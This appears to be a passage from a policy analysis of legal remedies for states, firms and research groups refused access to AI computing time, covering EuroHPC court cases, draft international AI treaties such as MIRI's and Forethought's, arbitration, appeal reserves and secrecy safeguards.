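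The university could still sue in the General Court, because Article 263 is open to applicants from outside the EU. It would normally have to file within about two months of learning of the decision, and a complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend that deadline. Its chances would depend on why EuroHPC had refused. If experts had found the science weak, the judges would probably apply the same plausibility test as in the CompBioMed3 case. They could look more closely at a finding that a start-up was too large to count as a small firm, since that is a question of law and fact rather than scientific opinion. If EuroHPC had refused because the machines were full, the university could contest little except the order in which applications had arrived.

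Delay is the greater difficulty. An AI for Science allocation lasts six months, while the CompBioMed3 plaintiffs waited 34 months for a judgment after EuroHPC rejected their request for review. The seabed companies obtained interim orders within about six weeks. EU judges can also order interim measures, but suspending a refusal does not by itself give an applicant any computing time.

EU courts also have no direct control over the host countries' share of computing time on each machine. An applicant that EuroHPC rejects may be able to ask a national computing center for some of that time, but if the center also refuses, any challenge will depend on national law.

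A similar question arises over the EU's planned AI Gigafactories, much larger computing centers that EuroHPC will set up with outside partners. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) invited bids for them in July 2026. The Council of the European Union (2025) had already clarified the conditions on which start-ups and small firms would get computing time there. A start-up whose application is rejected can sue EuroHPC in Luxembourg if EuroHPC made the decision, but may have to rely on a contract or a national court if the private partners made it.

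## What a state, a firm or a researcher denied AI compute could do

Unlike EuroHPC, a worldwide compute body would not be subject to any court unless governments provided for one in its treaty. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties on advanced AI, and the number of proposals is increasing, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The drafters have given much more thought to detecting violations than to correcting wrongful refusals.

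### What the drafts provide

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations to develop. These are the arithmetic steps of training, and their total roughly measures the compute used. Each government would regulate its own developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations. Article XII covers only disputes between states, which must settle them "by negotiation or by other peaceful means of the parties' choice". A state can therefore prevent any ruling by never agreeing on a method. The treaty would commit states to negotiate the creation of an agency but would not create one itself.

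The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and larger runs are illegal. Inspectors from either country "may withhold approval or require modifications." They must check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list, but the draft does not limit refusals to that ground or require inspectors to give reasons.

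Article XI of the MIRI draft allows any member state to "raise concerns regarding the implementation of this Agreement". The state it complains about must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and can act only if both agree, so a government that contests an American inspector's refusal would need American consent to overturn it.

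MIRI chose such short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before sabotaging or attacking a suspected violator's data centers. The clause is mainly a way to defuse suspicion between rivals, and it is poorly suited to an applicant who has been refused compute.

MIRI modeled its draft treaty on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives states up to ten days to answer. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, a commentary on the version of the draft that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the Convention also encourages states to refer cases to the International Court of Justice. Article XIV of the Convention, reproduced on the legal website Lewik, also lets two of the organization's bodies ask the Court for an advisory opinion. MIRI kept the quick answers but left out both routes to the Court. The book version did have a conference of all member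 states that elected the Executive Council, according to its *Article III*. The later paper has no such conference, so most members can complain only to the two governments in charge.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organization, modeled on the satellite operator Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the organization's approval to train other models using more than 10²⁷ operations. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Certain major decisions would require a two-thirds majority, but approval of a training run is not listed among them, so the United States could presumably refuse one alone. The proposal has no clause on disputes, which may be because it is, as Forethought says, a work in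 progress.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes between states | Negotiation or another agreed method | Explanation within five days, then the Executive Council | No clause |
| Appeal by a firm or researcher | None | None | None |
| Immunity of the organization | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice and loss of large chip clusters | No clause |

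Silence on immunity would probably not leave the organization open to lawsuits, because a headquarters agreement or national statutes could still protect it.

### The state that lost its share

If the treaty has no appeal clause, the middle-income state that wanted a share of the pool can ask the council to reconsider. It needs votes, and the council has already promised the computing time to members that will not want to give it up. A request for priority in the next round has a better chance because no one has to stop a running project.

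The International Court of Justice cannot hear a lawsuit against the organization. The state could propose arbitration after the refusal, but the council has little reason to accept. The court could give an advisory opinion only if a majority were willing to request one and the organization had a link to the UN that gave it the right to ask.

Even if the question reached the Court, the answer would depend on the treaty's wording. Liberia and Panama won their shipping case because the convention left the assembly no choice about certain seats. If the compute treaty reserved a fifth of the pool for members without a supercomputer, the judges could check whether the council had set that share aside. If it required only that the council allocate the pool "equitably", the judges would accept almost any allocation. In negotiations, a state that expects to be outvoted should therefore care more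 about the allocation formula than about the appeal clause.

A state's last resort is to leave the treaty, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains why this is difficult if the treaty has no exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Otherwise it needs every other party's consent. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only if nobody foresaw the change and it radically transforms the obligations that remain. Losing a vote over chips would hardly qualify, though Finke thinks the exception might apply if a country outside the agreement came close to overtaking the members in AI.

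An exit clause would let a state leave lawfully, but the threat to leave would be useful mainly to governments that contribute chips the others want. A middle-income state that left would lose its claim on the pool and still have to find chips. Under the MIRI draft, it would also have to hand over or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, before it could leave. It would then have less compute than it had after the refusal. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, so that members could respond in time if an outsider started to catch up.

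A review clause would help this state more than any of these steps, provided that it allowed a case against the organization itself. An appeal like the one in the Chicago Convention has to be brought against another state, and the members that received the computing time have done nothing wrong. Arbitration with the organization, as in the nuclear safeguards agreements, suits the dispute better. The clause should name an outside official to appoint arbitrators if either side fails to, because the WTO's appeals stopped when one government blocked appointments.

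The arbitrators could check whether the council had applied the formula, used the correct figures, and kept members with a direct interest from voting if the rules required it. They would not decide which country deserved the chips. If the state won, the council could make up the loss in the next round. Suppose the mistake deprived the state of 2 million hours of chip time and the next pool contains 100 million. The council would give it those 2 million first and divide the remaining 98 million as usual. The other members would each get slightly less time, but none would have to stop work already under way.

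### The firm with the misread file

The AI firm believes the secretariat misread its safety file when it refused the training run. If the treaty does not mention appeals, the firm may first consider a contract claim. If it already rents machines from the compute body, its contract may provide for arbitration. Under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), proceedings begin on the day the organization receives the notice of arbitration, so the body could not delay the start by failing to reply. But such a contract would almost certainly make access conditional on safety clearance, in which case refusing clearance would not breach it. A firm without a contract could not begin arbitration.

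The firm's home government may be more useful. Under the MIRI draft, the government has to report the planned run to the organization, with the training code and data, so it will already know the details. It could raise the misreading as a concern and receive an explanation within five days. That could be enough if the refusal rests on a plain mistake and the inspectors' government is willing to admit it. Otherwise, the two-member Executive Council decides. An American firm refused by a Chinese inspector would have its own government on the Council, but China could still block a reversal. A Brazilian firm's government would have no seat. The firm also needs a government that wants to help, and its competitors may be lobbying the same ministry.

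The firm would face the organization's immunity if it sued, and national law probably gives it no right to the approval anyway. It has better prospects against a national authority that enforces the refusal. All three drafts require governments to stop their own developers from exceeding the limits, which normally takes a national order that a national court can review. Yassin Kadi could not sue the UN, but he got the EU measure that implemented his UN sanctions listing annulled. In the United States in 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model, a customer with employees in Canada asked a court to set the directive aside, partly because it allegedly exceeded the department's legal powers (Mayer Brown 2026).

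A firm that won such a case might still be unable to go ahead with its training run. If a national court annulled the order, the firm would still lack the inspectors' approval, and a government that allowed the run would violate the treaty. Many judges would hesitate to put their country in that position.

A firm that had built a data center abroad might also claim money from the host state under an investment treaty. These treaties often let governments protect essential security interests, but arbitrators disagree about how much this allows. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* describes two cases in which tribunals reached different conclusions about the same Indian decision to cancel a lease of satellite spectrum on security grounds. Such a claim is too uncertain for a firm to rely on, and at best it would bring compensation years later.

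A review clause would let the firm challenge the refusal directly. The Convention on the Law of the Sea already gives this right to rejected mining applicants that have a sponsoring state, though nobody has used it. A compute treaty could let firms appeal without a sponsor. Requiring one would screen out hopeless cases, but it would also let a government block an appeal by a company it disliked.

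The clause would help more with errors of fact than with errors of judgment. If the secretariat refused because it thought the firm would release its model for public download, and the file plainly showed that the model would stay on monitored servers, reviewers could correct the mistake without taking any view on AI safety. If it refused because it found the firm's tests for biological weapons risks too weak, reviewers should normally defer. They could ask whether the officials had read the test results and explained their objection, but not whether the tests would have satisfied the reviewers themselves.

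### The research group below the cut-off

If the treaty doesn't mention appeals, the university group should ask for its scores and comments, correct the proposal and apply again. With several application rounds a year, this would probably be faster than any complaint.

The group can also write to its home government. A minister is unlikely to change plans for a council meeting because of one small project, but might do so because of a pattern of rejections. If a country's universities have submitted 40 proposals and the compute body has approved only one, the government has a reason to ask how the evaluators work. The group may do better to collect such figures with other universities than to argue about its own score or sue at home, where its case would fail for the same reasons as the firm's.

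A review clause should give researchers an easy way to correct factual mistakes. Suppose the cut-off is 70 points and a group received 69 because an evaluator deducted three points for a missing data management plan, which was actually on page 12 of the application. A review limited to procedure, like the one the EU offers for its research grants, would leave the score at 69. An official with the power to correct plain errors could restore the points in an afternoon, and the group would qualify with 72.

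A complete new evaluation costs much more and may not be more accurate. Experts often disagree about proposals close to a cut-off, and a fresh panel could just as well award 66. It would make sense to order one only if the first panel had a conflict of interest or made so many mistakes that no one could tell what the score should have been.

An ombudsman like the EU's would suit complaints about poor administration. It could also find patterns that no single applicant would see, such as evaluators regularly marking down proposals in languages with few speakers. But even if the body allocating compute agreed with the ombudsman that it had treated an applicant badly, it might have no compute left to give.

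The treaty should also let each member of a research consortium complain in its own name, as the EU court allowed in the EuroHPC case.

### Forty-two months for a six-month project

The EuroHPC applicants waited almost 42 months from refusal to judgment, long enough for a team to complete seven six-month training projects in a row. In a case that slow, the university group's eighteen-month contracts would have run out two years before the ruling.

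The seabed companies obtained an interim order in about six weeks, less than a quarter of the length of a six-month project. That delay is reasonable, but the companies already held contracts, and the order protected them while the Authority's inquiry continued. An applicant that has received no compute has no existing allocation for a court to preserve. Judges would also be reluctant to take chips away from another team in the middle of its work.

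Nobody can store computing time either, so an hour that the body gives to a competitor in March can't be recovered. If a tribunal annuls the refusal three years later, the body must make a new decision, and it may refuse again because its machines really are fully booked.

By then the machines may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a 42-month case could outlast the computer it was about. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 50,000 GPU-hours at the time of the refusal would take about 44,000 after six weeks and only about 1,100 after 42 months. The group could do more with 50,000 hours than it could have at the time of the refusal, but someone with about a fiftieth of that would probably have already trained the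 model it first proposed.

A firm could win its appeal against a refusal and then find that its planned training run exceeds a new limit. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, though the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

Money could compensate for some of the loss, but the amount would be difficult to calculate because a firm denied compute would have to prove what it would have earned with a model it never trained. A doctoral student who needed the results for a thesis would have even less financial loss to claim.

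### A reserve for successful appeals

The compute body could make annulment more useful to applicants by reserving machine time each year for those who win on appeal. Suppose it refuses 600 applications a year, 10 percent of those applicants appeal, and 15 percent of the appeals succeed. Of the 60 appeals, 9 would then lead to an award. If each award is 50,000 GPU-hours, the reserve has to hold 450,000 GPU-hours, or about 51 chips running all year.

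If the body also approves 400 applications of the same size, it allocates 20 million hours through its ordinary process, and the reserve equals a little over 2 percent of that. Keeping the reserve means the body approves about nine fewer projects in the first round. Those would have been the lowest-ranked of the successful proposals, so the reserve looks worthwhile if the reviewers are usually right.

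Nine is only an average, though. If each of the 60 appeals has a 15 percent chance of success, independently of the others, more than nine will succeed in about 41 percent of years. A reserve for 14 awards, or 700,000 hours, would be enough in 97 percent of years and would equal 3.5 percent of the ordinary allocation. A body that found this reserve too large could keep the smaller one and put any winners it could not cover first in the next year's queue.

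The reserve might also encourage more applicants to appeal. If twice as many appealed and the same share succeeded, the body would need 900,000 hours on average. The extra appeals would probably be weaker, so it should need fewer hours than that, but it would be sensible to review the size of the reserve every year.

Since hours cannot be saved until December, the body would have to hold back about 37,500 a month. Short jobs that can start almost at once could use any hours that no winner had claimed. EuroHPC already approves small allocations for start-ups within two working days, so there should be users for leftover time. The chips would then rarely sit idle, though the staff would have more scheduling to do.

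Such a reserve works best for the university group, which needs a modest amount of a shared resource. A state's share may be far too large for the reserve to cover, so correcting the next allocation is more practical. The reserve doesn't help the firm if it has its own data center and lacks only permission.

### Keeping appeals safe

A body that refuses access to compute for safety reasons has good reason to worry about appeals. Reviewers could mistakenly allow a training run that produces a model capable of helping someone design a pathogen. A hearing might reveal how inspectors detect secret training, or expose a company's code to its rivals. A rich company could also appeal every refusal until officials found it easier to approve its runs than to defend their refusals.

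A refusal should stand while the appeal is pending, because this removes much of the danger of a harmful release. A developer can copy a trained model within hours, and no later ruling can reliably recall the copies, whereas a training run that starts two months late can still take place. A compute treaty should not copy the rule in the MH17 case, where Russia's appeal automatically suspended the decision against it. The MIRI draft also allows the technical body to pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. If an appeal suspended such an order, the developer might finish the run before the appeal was decided.

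This rule harms applicants who were wrongly refused. With nine successful appeals a year, each taking eight weeks, they would lose a total of 72 weeks of work. Officials would also have little reason to hurry, because delay would not hurt them. The loss is smaller if applicants can continue with minor experiments. The MIRI draft requires no approval below 10²² operations, a level that 16 H100 chips reach in about a week. If the body refused only because its machines were full, there is no safety reason for such a strict rule, and a reviewer could order the body to reserve the disputed hours until the appeal ends.

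When evidence is secret, reviewers need security clearance and access to the whole file, including intelligence. The UN's sanctions Ombudsperson negotiates access to such material with each government separately, which leaves gaps. The compute treaty could instead allow evidence to be used only if it is disclosed to the reviewers, and the applicant would receive a summary. Reviewers could protect the applicant's own secrets by following the safeguards that the MIRI draft prescribes for inspectors, who examine code and data at the training site and may not take any away.

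This part of the design probably has the most serious drawbacks. Few people understand both AI training and intelligence work, and the United States and China would each distrust reviewers whom the other had cleared. Applicants would have to answer evidence they had seen only in outline. Some governments would rather drop a true accusation than reveal its source, and a dangerous training run might then go ahead. To limit that risk, the treaty could let the body refuse again on other grounds, if it had evidence the reviewers could see.

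Appeals should also have deadlines measured in weeks. An applicant could have 14 days to file and the body 14 days to answer, with a decision 28 days later. These eight weeks are still almost a third of a six-month project. If three reviewers each spent five days on a case, 60 appeals a year would take 900 working days, or roughly four full-time posts. Short deadlines would cause some mistakes, especially where reviewers need to repeat a technical test, so reviewers should be able to extend a safety case once. If they miss the final date, a safety refusal has to remain in force, because otherwise a developer could gain approval by submitting more documents than they could read in time. If they miss it in a dispute over a score, the group could receive compute hours from the reserve.

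Every refusal should come with reasons, even if nobody appeals. At two hours each, 600 refusals would take 1,200 hours of staff time, less than one full-time post. After the Qatar airspace dispute, the International Court of Justice said it could review the aviation council's decisions better if the council explained them. Clear reasons would also persuade some applicants that an appeal was pointless, which might save more time than writing the reasons took. But applicants would learn which phrases satisfy evaluators. A detailed explanation of why certain training data are dangerous could also help someone with bad intentions, so the body should keep that part in a confidential annex for the reviewers.

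To keep a firm from exhausting the staff, the body could allow one appeal per refusal, limit its length, and require new evidence to go into a new application. It could also charge a fee that rises with the amount of compute requested, so that the university group paid nothing and a firm planning an enormous run covered the full cost of its appeal. These limits would sometimes hurt an honest company with a complicated case. The reviewers should be able to waive the fee for a young firm that needs a lot of compute but has little cash.

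The United States and China might still object to outsiders who could overrule their inspectors, and no treaty like MIRI's can work without both countries. They would find it easier to accept reviewers who could annul a refusal but not approve the run. After an annulment, different inspectors would have ten days to decide the case and would have to address the error in writing. They could refuse again, and a firm with a good case might gain only a better explanation. But a firm whose file the secretariat had misread would have a fair chance, because officials could not base a second refusal on the same mistake.
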